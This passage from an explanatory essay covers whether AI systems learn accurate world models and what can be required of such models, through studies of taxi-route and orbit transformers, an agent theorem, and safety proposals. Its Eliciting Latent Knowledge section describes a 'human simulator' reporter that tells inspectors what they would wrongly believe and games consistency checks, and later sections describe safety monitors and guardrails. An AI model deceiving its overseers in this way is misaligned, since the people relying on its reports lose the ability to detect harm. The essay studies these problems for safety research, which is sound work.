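| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Altered shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The researchers then tried to draw the map that the networks' routes implied. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. A few random errors can't explain this, because when the researchers put errors into correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

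### A good map and a lost driver

A map reconstructed from the routes a network generates can look wrong either because the network's internal map is wrong or because the network fails to track its position on an accurate one. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal workings of the network trained on random walks and concluded that its map is accurate but it fails to track its position.

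They found a distinct pattern of activity for each intersection. For 99.6 percent of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could tell from the activity at least nine times out of ten. To test whether the network uses these patterns, they replaced the pattern for the taxi's position with that of another intersection next to the destination. In 93 percent of 200 trials, the network chose the turn that would be right from there. With patterns for random intersections, it did so in 8 percent.

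The patterns overlap because the network packs thousands of intersections into a small space. On unfamiliar rides, the signal for the true position weakens and the pattern for another intersection can take over, so the network makes a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's true position. Vafa and colleagues drew their map from unfamiliar rides, which typically started 32 moves from the destination, compared with 9 in training. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the true position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent.

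They also questioned the test of whether the network treats routes to the same place alike. They examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test, and found that the network had located both routes at the correct intersection in every pair. So a low score on the test doesn't show that the network has confused two places.

This is strong evidence that the random-walk network has a better map than its routes suggested. The evidence doesn't extend to the networks trained on shortest paths, where Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the position at only 13 to 17 percent of intersections and almost every ride failed under the harshest detours. Even the random-walk network failed 28 percent of those rides after the researchers had strengthened its signal, so an accurate map was not enough to make it adequate for driving with detours. Accuracy was also not enough for the storm-surge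 model when harbor staff misread its output.

### The inductive bias probe

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses. Newton explained them by a force that also explained much else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the force behind them. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer on the positions of the planets. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position.

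To find out what else the network had learned, the researchers devised an *inductive bias probe*. Any system that learns from a few examples has to guess about the rest, and its guesses depend on which cases it treats as alike. A simple example is a marker that starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and moves right (R) or left (L). The sequences R and RRL both end at position 2, and RR ends at position 3. The probe works like this:

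1. The researchers choose the world model they want to test for, which assigns each sequence a state. Here the state is the marker's position.
2. They invent a small task that depends only on the state. They give each position a 0 or a 1 at random, such as 1 for position 2 and 0 for position 3, and label 100 sequences accordingly.
3. They train a copy of the network on these labels and record its predictions for other sequences.
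4. They repeat this with new random labels and a fresh copy, 100 times in all.
5. They check how often the copies give the same prediction for two sequences that end in the same state, and how often they give different predictions for two that end in different states.

If the network relies on position, every copy should label R and RRL alike, and R and RR should get different labels about half the time. The researchers rescale both results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On the line of five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same state alike and 0.68 for telling different states apart, although its top prediction was always a legal move. On the board game Othello, it scored 0.70 and 0.62. It was worse at telling two boards apart when they allowed the same legal moves, which suggests it had partly learned to sort boards by their legal moves.

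For the orbits, the state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues compared the network's predictions with those of a simple model that was given the true state. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

They also tested it on gravity directly. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is

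F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the network further on examples of this force and then had a program search for the formula that best fitted its new predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas. In one of them, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance at all. A much simpler method, which based each prediction on the two most similar known cases, led the program to Newton's law all five times when it had the true states to work with.

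Like Ptolemy's model of the Moon, the orbit network predicts positions well but is misleading in other respects. A network that scores poorly on the probe may still have learned something transferable. After further training, the Othello transformer correctly identified which player had more pieces 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for a network trained from scratch. The probe's usefulness also depends on the state chosen in step 1. It can show that a network doesn't rely on the expected state, but researchers have to guess and test again to find out what the network relies on instead.

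### Kepler or Newton?

The orbit network may have failed simply because it didn't represent positions accurately. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started with unrelated random numbers for each bin, so it had to learn from the data which bins were neighbors. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the trained network and found that it had learned this only roughly. The numbers it had learned for the bins accounted for about 86 percent of the variation in the coordinates. Without accurate positions, a network can't work out the distances it needs to work out gravity.

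They therefore gave a transformer ordinary coordinates and added noise during training, so that small errors wouldn't build up. It then fitted an ellipse to all the earlier positions and continued the curve, much as Kepler might have done. To get something closer to Newton, they let the network see only the most recent positions. Over a short time h, a planet moves roughly according to

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + h² × acceleration

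The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed. Only the last term involves gravity. A network that is given just two positions can't fit an ellipse to them, so it has to compute the acceleration. Liu and colleagues report that networks restricted in this way represent the force.

This suggests that the original failure came from how the researchers set up the network, not from a general inability of transformers to learn physics. But the remedy required some knowledge of the answer. Liu and colleagues limited the network to recent positions because they knew that these are enough to apply Newton's laws. Their simulated suns also all had the same mass, whereas those of Vafa and colleagues varied by a factor of ten. Someone studying an unknown system wouldn't know which restriction to impose, and couldn't tell from accurate predictions of the orbits whether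 the network had learned ellipses or forces.

### A theorem about general agents

However, a mathematical result seems to support the idea that AI systems that perform well learn accurate world models. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* (first titled *General agents need world models*) that anyone can estimate how an environment works from the behavior of an agent that succeeds at enough different goals in it.

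The warehouse robot can illustrate the method. A hard push blocks the fire door 20 percent of the time, but a tester doesn't know this figure and can't see inside the robot. The tester tells the robot to push the box hard 100 times, returning the box to the start after each push, and to choose one of two goals, either blocking the door at most r times or blocking it more than r times. The robot must first turn left if it chooses "at most" and right if it chooses "more", so the tester can see its choice from its first move.

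If r is 5, the robot should turn right, because it will almost certainly block the door more than 5 times. As the tester raises r, a perfect robot switches to the left at r = 20, since the chance of blocking the door at most 19 times is 46 percent and at most 20 times is 56 percent. The tester can conclude that the probability of a single push blocking the door is between about 0.196 and 0.206. With only 10 pushes, the robot would switch at r = 2, and the tester would know only that it is between about 0.16 and 0.26. An imperfect robot may pick the slightly less likely goal when the two are close, so its switching point is less exact.

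The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The probabilities of moving between states don't change over time.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions.
- For every goal with up to n steps, including choices between goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

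If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the estimate is off by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.2, this gives the following limits on the error:

| Steps in the longest goals (n) | Agent reaches at least 90 percent of the best chance (δ = 0.1) | Agent reaches at least 10 percent of the best chance (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
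| 101 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 10,001 | 0.006 | 0.018 |

An agent that meets the condition for very long goals must therefore encode accurate probabilities, even if it performs far worse than the best possible agent. The proof needs only a small set of choices like the robot's, not every goal.

The limit is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.0047, almost five times the probability. An agent could meet the theorem's conditions and still encode nothing about an accident that happens once in a thousand tries.

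Agents whose goals all concern only the next state are an exception. They can perform perfectly without encoding any of the probabilities. A robot whose goal is to block the door with its next push should push hard whether that works 20 percent of the time or 90 percent, as long as a gentle push never works. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can narrow down the probabilities from such an agent's behavior.

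They also tried their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As the agents gained experience and could handle longer goals, the estimates improved at about the rate the theorem predicts. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the last assumption, but the estimates were still accurate on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state and to less general agents.

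The theorem shows that an agent's behavior contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent stores this information in a separate part or uses it to plan.

### Narrow success and wide success

The theorem and the experiments are compatible because the theorem is about agents that succeed at a wide range of goals, while the networks in the experiments had each learned one narrow task. The orbit network only continued sequences like those it was trained on and did not pursue any goal.

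The taxi networks come closer to being agents. Each turn in Manhattan leads to exactly one place, so P is always 0 or 1 and the theorem's limit on the error is zero. A taxi network that met the theorem's conditions, even for goals of only two steps, would have to encode every street correctly. The network trained on shortest paths doesn't come close to meeting them, since a detour at one turn in ten made 92 percent of its rides fail. The random-walk network was trained on far more varied situations. It handled detours much better and, as Beckmann and colleagues found, also had a much better map. This fits the earlier results on value equivalence, where a false model could match the truth for one fixed reward but not for every reward.

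High scores on a single task are weak evidence that an AI system has an accurate world model. Success at many long and varied goals is much stronger evidence, but evaluators of real systems see success only on a sample of goals and have to judge whether that sample is varied enough.

### Thermometers that disagree

A system that predicts a quantity well may still measure it poorly. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) calls a learned measurement *stable* if different models, each trained in a legitimate way to measure the same thing, give matching readings wherever that thing stays the same.

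Suppose two learned thermometers are both correct at 15 °C. The first overstates any difference from 15 °C by 10 percent, and the second understates it by 10 percent.

| True temperature | First thermometer | Second thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 4 °C | 6 °C |
| 15 °C | 15 °C | 15 °C |
| 25 °C | 26 °C | 24 °C |

The two models always have errors of the same size, so they get the same score on any test of average accuracy. But a scientist who wants to know how much warmer summer is than winter gets 22 degrees from one and 18 from the other.

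Žliobaitė found a real case of this kind in a public dataset of air-quality readings. Two simple models estimated the temperature from partly different sensors. After training on data from an early period, they had similar errors in a later one, gave similarly reliable margins of error, and were about equally robust to added noise. But the difference between their estimates changed systematically with the true temperature. Standard tests miss this because they evaluate one model at a time.

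The case involves only two models, and Žliobaitė deliberately gave them different sensors, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is. Agreement between models wouldn't prove them accurate either, because they can share an error, as the London rainfall models did. Žliobaitė doesn't object to using unstable models for prediction. The trouble starts when someone repurposes a prediction that is right on average, treating it as a measurement that can be compared across places or years.

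### From small networks to large systems

The largest taxi network had 1.5 billion adjustable numbers and the orbit network had 109 million, and each learned from a single type of data. Large language models are far bigger and learn from text on almost every subject. The results from the smaller networks show that a system can predict almost perfectly and still have a poor world model, but not how often this happens in large systems.

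These papers include few direct tests of large systems, and those tests are small. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had one definite answer, but it scored 0.21 out of 1 on a test of whether models treat equivalent sets of statements alike. For example, "A is in seat 1" and "B is in seat 2" leave the same single arrangement as "A is in seat 1" and "C is in seat 3", so any statement that can truthfully follow one pair can also follow the other. The best of the eight models on this test, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, scored 0.53.

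In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested three newer systems, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on five simulated solar systems. They gave each one a planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at 10 of them, and asked for the force at the rest. Most of the answers were poor, although the missing forces could be calculated from the data using Newton's law. In the sample prompt, for example, the planet is about 27.0 units from the sun when the force is 0.0000291. At the last moment it is 25.6 units away, so the force is 0.0000291 × (27.0 / 25.6)², or about 0.000032.

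However, the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, and Newton's law surely appeared many times in the systems' training data. The systems may have learned the law but failed to apply it here, much as the taxi network had a good map but lost track of its position on it. A person who uses such a system for a new problem gets a wrong answer whether the system failed to apply the law or never learned it. But a hint that the numbers are forces might be enough to fix the first failure, while the second would require more training.

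## What can be required of an AI world model whose uses are unknown?

Nobody can say whether a world model is adequate for an unnamed purpose, but its makers can still set requirements in advance. They can insist that someone assess every new use, confine the model to conditions they have tested, train it to serve a class of purposes, or aim for a true model that includes estimates of its own uncertainty. All of these depend on people checking some of the model's results, and people have no way to check others.

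### A thief who fools the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor calculates what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of these might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the predicted video looks just as good.

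To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues would therefore like to train another part, the reporter, to use those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" But people can reliably answer such questions only in cases they understand, so they would have to train the reporter on those cases and hope that it also answers correctly in the others.

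Two different reporters would both do well in this training. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor has computed into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer. If people judge 1,000 training cases correctly, both reporters match all 1,000 answers. If people get 10 of them wrong, the human simulator still matches all 1,000 because it reproduces their mistakes, while the direct translator matches 990. When a theft is too well hidden for people to notice, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

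Asking more questions may not expose the human simulator. Suppose an inspector also asks whether anyone has entered the vault and whether the camera is working. The human simulator gives the answers that someone fooled by the thief would give: the diamond is there, nobody came in, and the camera is working. These answers agree because the thief's false story is consistent.

A sharper check compares nearly identical cases. If the reporter mentions a fake screen in front of the camera only when the screen has a visible tear, the inspector has reason to be suspicious. But Christiano and colleagues expect a reporter could learn to give whatever answers pass such checks. They suspect there is always a way to cheat, since otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. They call this argument "very far from watertight" and think there may be some check that is easiest to pass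 by answering honestly.

Better-informed labels help only up to a point. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover, and the person who planned a trick using one of them labels the case. A reporter that simulates observers will get the case wrong if they overlook that weakness. But a reporter that simulates someone who checks all 100 will get it right, and will still miss an attack that relies on physics nobody understands. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers another idea, rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A reporter could pass by using that state as a source of randomness to choose among the stories that fit the video.

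This thought experiment shows that a model can get a perfect score on questions people can answer and still be wrong wherever people would be wrong. It doesn't show that real systems turn into human simulators. Christiano and colleagues deliberately reject any training method if they can describe one plausible way it could fail.

### Assessing each use afresh

If nobody knows how a model will be used, the obvious requirement is that whoever finds a new use tests the model for it. The EU AI Act takes roughly this approach when a school starts using a chatbot to grade exams.

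This works best when new uses are rare and results come quickly. The wind turbine company, for example, could collect its 59 consecutive successes in about two months.

But suppose a laboratory runs 30,000 AI agents at a time and each takes up one new kind of task a day. To test every task to the same standard, people would have to make 59 checks per task, or about 1.8 million a day. At ten minutes a check, this is full-time work for about 37,000 people. If only one agent in a hundred took up a new kind of task each day, about 370 people would be enough. So a laboratory might keep pace if it could reliably tell new uses from old ones, but otherwise it almost certainly couldn't.

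Human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. In one of the company's future scenarios, firms of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. If a program takes nine hours to write and one to review, writing it instantly makes the whole job only ten times faster, so anyone in a hurry will want to shorten the review.

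AI systems could do much of the checking, but someone would have to establish that they are adequate checkers, and one that learned from human verdicts might be a human simulator. The use can also change without anyone noticing. Someone may give a crate of glass bottles to a robot that has pushed cardboard boxes for a year, and may not think of this as a new use.

### Confining the model to a tested domain

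A company can avoid some of these assessments by stating where its model works and keeping the AI system from acting anywhere else. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a strict version of this. They point out that thorough testing is expensive and that developers have to pay for it again with each new system, which tempts them to cut corners. Their alternative has three parts:

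- A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states in mathematical terms which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates a limit on the chance that it doesn't.

Dalrymple and colleagues apply an adequacy standard to the world model. It need not be complete, and how much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people will use the system. They also want the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to overestimate the dangers where it can't be exact.

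In the warehouse, the specification might be that the robot blocks the fire door in no more than one shift in a thousand. The world model might cover boxes of up to 20 kilograms on a dry floor. If a sensor detects water, a monitor switches control from the main program to a backup, which stops the robot. A moving car can't simply switch off its controller, so its backup must be able to bring it to safety. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a full set of rules for the expected conditions and a smaller set that the backup maintains in other conditions.

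The best case is a machine whose surroundings engineers know or control, such as an aircraft controller. Even there, the proof is only as good as the world model. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a plan with a proof of safety for n steps will really be safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.0001, this gives:

| Steps | Guaranteed chance of safety |
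|---|---|
| 100 | 99 percent |
| 1,000 | 90 percent |
| 10,000 | 37 percent |

One remedy is to let the system run for a limited time and then stop it unless the verifier approves it again.

A monitor can detect a departure from the tested domain only if it measures something that reveals the departure. A sensor that checks whether the floor is dry won't detect that somebody has put wheels on a box. The system's own success can also change its surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, and then a safety record from a million earlier miles may no longer apply.

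The difficulty is greatest for systems that talk to the public. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, engineers would need a definition of harm and a very detailed model of the people who might follow the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could allow for a set of possible human behaviors, and the verifier would have to check them all. This is cautious, but if the set includes a person jumping in front of a robot at any moment, the verifier may not approve any movement by the robot.

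Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. One reply is that physicists do have a complete formal understanding of the fundamental laws. That isn't enough, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from those laws.

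Dickson also discusses what it would take to prove a piece of DNA safe, which could mean simulating whole human bodies, with some 36 trillion cells each, for years. A commenter on Dickson's article agrees that this is practically impossible but says that the actual proposal was to check narrower questions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* does include narrow goals of this kind, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. So the defense succeeds for a named danger. It does little for a model that people might use for anything. (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from one of the proposal's authors, counts Dickson's article among the two most substantive criticisms.)

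The main public test of the idea has also become narrower. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on the Safeguarded AI program, which Dalrymple launched. ARIA originally planned to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs in a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would assess and reduce the risks from other AI agents. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The program moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for mathematical modeling and proof, and its first applications will be in cybersecurity.

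ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that AI advanced faster than expected, which refuted the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. ARIA canceled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though the first round continues to its scheduled end. The program is due to finish at the end of 2027, and ARIA is still taking proposals, which it reviews quarterly.

Software is a good place to start because engineers can analyze a program's exact text, whereas they have to estimate how a floor or a human body behaves. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs could be correct and the systems still unsafe because the model left those properties out.

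### Training for a whole class of purposes

A model's makers can train it to be good enough for many users at once, instead of restricting how people use it. Computer scientists have worked out how to do this for forecasts of a single event, such as whether a push will block the door. They represent each user's purpose as a *loss function*, which specifies how bad each action would be for each possible outcome.

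Suppose the floor is dry, damp or wet equally often, and the door gets blocked in 5, 25 and 60 percent of pushes respectively, or 30 percent overall. A model that always forecasts 30 percent is *calibrated*, meaning that among the cases it gives a particular probability, the event happens that often. But for wet floors, its forecast is half the actual rate.

A model is *multicalibrated* with respect to a collection of groups if it is calibrated within every group. Let y be 1 if the door gets blocked and 0 if it doesn't, and let c(x) be 1 if case x is in a certain group and 0 if it isn't. Then for each group, and for each probability v that the model gives, the condition is

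average of c(x) × (y − v), over the cases with forecast v, = 0

A model that forecasts 5, 25 and 60 percent for the three kinds of floor satisfies this for the groups dry, damp and wet. In *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2023), c can be any function from a chosen set, not just a yes-or-no group.

Now suppose two warehouses use the same model. Either can send a guard to watch the door during a push for 10 euros. If the door gets blocked with no guard there, it costs a paint warehouse 50 euros on average and a brick warehouse 25. The paint warehouse should therefore send a guard if the chance is above 20 percent, and the brick warehouse if it is above 40 percent. The average costs per push are:

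| | One forecast for all floors | A forecast for each kind of floor |
|---|---|---|
| Paint warehouse | Always sends a guard: 10 euros | Sends one for damp and wet floors: 7.50 euros |
| Brick warehouse | Never sends a guard: 7.50 euros | Sends one for wet floors only: 5.83 euros |

The multicalibrated model saves both warehouses money, although they act differently on the same forecast for a damp floor. Its makers didn't have to know either warehouse's costs. Such a model is called an *omnipredictor*, which means that for every loss function in a chosen class, picking the best action for each forecast does nearly as well as following the best rule in a chosen benchmark set.

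Gopalan and colleagues introduced the idea in *Omnipredictors* (2021) and proved that multicalibration is enough if the loss functions meet two conditions. A small change in the action must change the loss only slightly, and an action halfway between two others must never cost more than the average of the two. (The guard decision fits if a warehouse can also send a guard with some probability.)

The proof compares the model with any rule from the benchmark set. Because the model is multicalibrated, the rule's choices among the cases with a forecast of 25 percent have almost no relation to whether the door gets blocked, so the rule gains almost nothing by treating these cases differently. The second condition then implies that the rule would do about as well or better if it always took its average action in these cases. A user of the model also takes a single action in all of them, but picks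 the best one for a 25 percent chance.

Later results rely on weaker assumptions. According to *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023), a stronger version of the theorem drops the second condition on losses and requires only that the model be calibrated overall and *multiaccurate*, meaning right on average in each group. *Improved Bounds for Swap Multicalibration and Swap Omniprediction* (2025) notes that multicalibration is sufficient for omniprediction but not necessary.

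Another way to state such requirements is *outcome indistinguishability*. A model passes if no test in a chosen set can distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones drawn from the model's probabilities. One test might count blocked doors on wet floors. The model that always forecasts 30 percent fails this test because it produces about 30 blocked doors in 100 simulated pushes, while 100 real pushes produce about 60.

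The choice of tests matters. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) describes a version for decisions, which checks whether users' average losses are what the model implies. The model that always forecasts 30 percent passes this test for both warehouses because the costs it implies, 10 and 7.50 euros, are the actual costs. Yet both warehouses could have paid less. To guarantee omniprediction, the model also has to be multiaccurate. Similarly, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains that calibration alone doesn't ensure a small loss, but multicalibration for a rich collection of groups does.

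### What many purposes cost

Serving many purposes can take little more data than serving one. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) studies losses for which a forecaster does best by reporting the true probability. Some methods achieve almost as low an error on all of these losses at once as is possible on one. Methods that use multicalibration need more data. With n observations, the error for a single loss shrinks roughly like n^(−1/2), and these methods add an error that shrinks no faster than n^(−2/5). For a million observations, ignoring constants, they add 0.004 to an error of 0.001.

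Multicalibration may still be worth having for its own sake. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) gives a method that achieves an error of ε with roughly 1/ε³ observations, which is the best possible rate. Halving the error takes about eight times as much data. The resulting model always gives the same forecast for the same case, whereas the forecasts of earlier omnipredictors that used as little data were partly random.

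Guaranteeing a small extra loss can take far more observations when there are more than two outcomes. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) guarantees an extra loss of at most 9ε for k outcomes, using a number of observations that grows like k × (1/ε)^(k+1). With ε = 0.01, which limits the extra loss to 0.09, and leaving out constants, the formula gives 2 million observations for two outcomes, 300 million for the three outcomes of the push and 10²³ for ten outcomes. A better method might need far fewer, but a world model usually has to distinguish many more than ten outcomes. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (2026) mentions other extensions, including one to regression, where the outcome is a quantity.

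An omnipredictor can also be far from the truth. Suppose that on wet floors, heavy boxes block the door 90 percent of the time and light ones 30 percent, and both are equally common. The forecast of 60 percent is still right on average for wet floors. If the brick warehouse knew which boxes were heavy, it could send a guard only for those and save another 1.25 euros per push on wet floors. The guarantee doesn't cover this saving, because no rule in the benchmark set uses weight. An omnipredictor therefore doesn't need a small total variation distance from the truth, which would limit the error for every payoff.

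The guarantee applies to cases like those in the training data, though some changes do no harm. If 80 percent of floors are wet in winter and the rest are evenly split between dry and damp, the door gets blocked in 51 percent of pushes, but the separate forecasts for dry, damp and wet floors are all still correct. Researchers have used multicalibration in this way to adapt models to new populations. Multicalibration won't help if the warehouse lays a new floor on which wet boxes slide further.

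Some purposes fall outside the chosen class. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* extends the theory to losses that depend on facts about the case, for example if a blocked door does more harm when people are in the building. But a forecast about the door will not help someone who wants to know whether the bottles in the box broke, whichever losses are chosen.

The theory is also about forecasts, but a robot has to choose actions that change the outcome. Posting a guard doesn't affect how far the box slides, but pushing the box gently does. So the robot needs a forecast for each kind of push, including pushes it has rarely tried. And if a camera supplies the outcomes, training will fit the forecasts to what the camera shows, even if a thief has tampered with the camera.

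### Aiming at truth and stating the uncertainty

Another approach is to try to make the model true instead of listing its purposes, with honest probabilities where the evidence doesn't settle a question. Requiring it to be right every time would be too demanding. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proves that if a system never makes a false claim, and people assume that it never does, then there are problems that a person can easily solve and the system can't. The result depends on strict definitions and doesn't rule out a system that gives probabilities or sometimes declines to answer.

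Yoshua Bengio and others proposed such a system, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It is meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops its predictor, which takes a statement in ordinary language and estimates its *Bayesian posterior*, the probability obtained by updating some prior probabilities on all the data.

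A world model that gives a posterior over outcomes would suit users whose purposes nobody knows in advance. Suppose the posterior gives a 70 percent chance that a region will warm by 2.5 °C and a 30 percent chance that it will warm by 5 °C. An electricity company that needs the average can calculate 3.25 °C. A city building a flood wall can instead prepare for the 30 percent chance of 5 °C.

Bengio and colleagues also want to keep the system from merely imitating people. Before training, a program would rewrite most of the data as records of who claimed what. "The diamond is safe" would become "the inspector said that the diamond is safe", and whether the diamond really is safe would be a separate, unknown fact for the system to estimate. Training would never reward a prediction for what happens after people act on it, so it would not encourage the system to tell people what they want to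 hear.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 plans for the vault end in theft. Inspectors say "safe" for all 900 safe plans and also for 40 well-hidden thefts. A human simulator says "safe" in all 940 cases. A system that treats the inspectors' "safe" as evidence gives the diamond a 900 in 940 chance of being safe, or about 96 percent. An owner may find a 4 percent risk of theft too high.

But to arrive at 96 percent, the system has to estimate how many thefts the inspectors miss. Diamonds that later turn up in pawnshops reveal some of them. If other thefts never leave evidence that anyone recognizes, the estimate depends mostly on the prior probabilities. Bengio and colleagues say the posterior can be wrong because of too little data, a bad prior or a set of hypotheses that leaves out the truth. Their safety argument compares the system with the posterior, not the real world, and doesn't cover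 harm from honest mistakes. Those mistakes may be the main danger for someone who puts the system to an unplanned use.

A *guardrail* would use the predictor to estimate how much more likely harm becomes if the system gives an answer, and would withhold the answer if the increase is too large. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that training is unlikely to produce one, because coordinated underestimates are rare among the possible predictors and training does not directly reward them.

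A human simulator makes coordinated errors of this sort, since it is wrong wherever people are wrong. Separating claims from facts should keep training from favoring such a simulator, but Bengio and colleagues have so far specified only what the program that separates them must achieve, not how it would work. They also say that a statement's wording isn't enough to give it the right meaning. "The diamond is safe" could come to mean whatever best explains what inspectors say, which might be how the vault looks to them.

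Inspectors can check the system's calibration, but they can't compare its answers with the exact posterior, because calculating that would normally take far too much computation. If they collect 1,000 statements to which the system gave a probability of 90 percent, about 900 should turn out to be true, though they can include only statements whose truth they eventually learn. They can also stage thefts and withhold the evidence, much as climate scientists tested a reconstruction method on invented temperatures. A system that gives these thefts a high probability has done something that a simulator of ordinary inspectors could not. The test would still leave out methods of theft that the inspectors can't think of.

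The system could also return the intermediate statements it used to reach an answer. If one of them is that someone cut the camera's cable at two in the morning, an inspector can examine the cable. This may reveal a theft that nobody could have detected from the video, as long as a person can check at least one step in the explanation.
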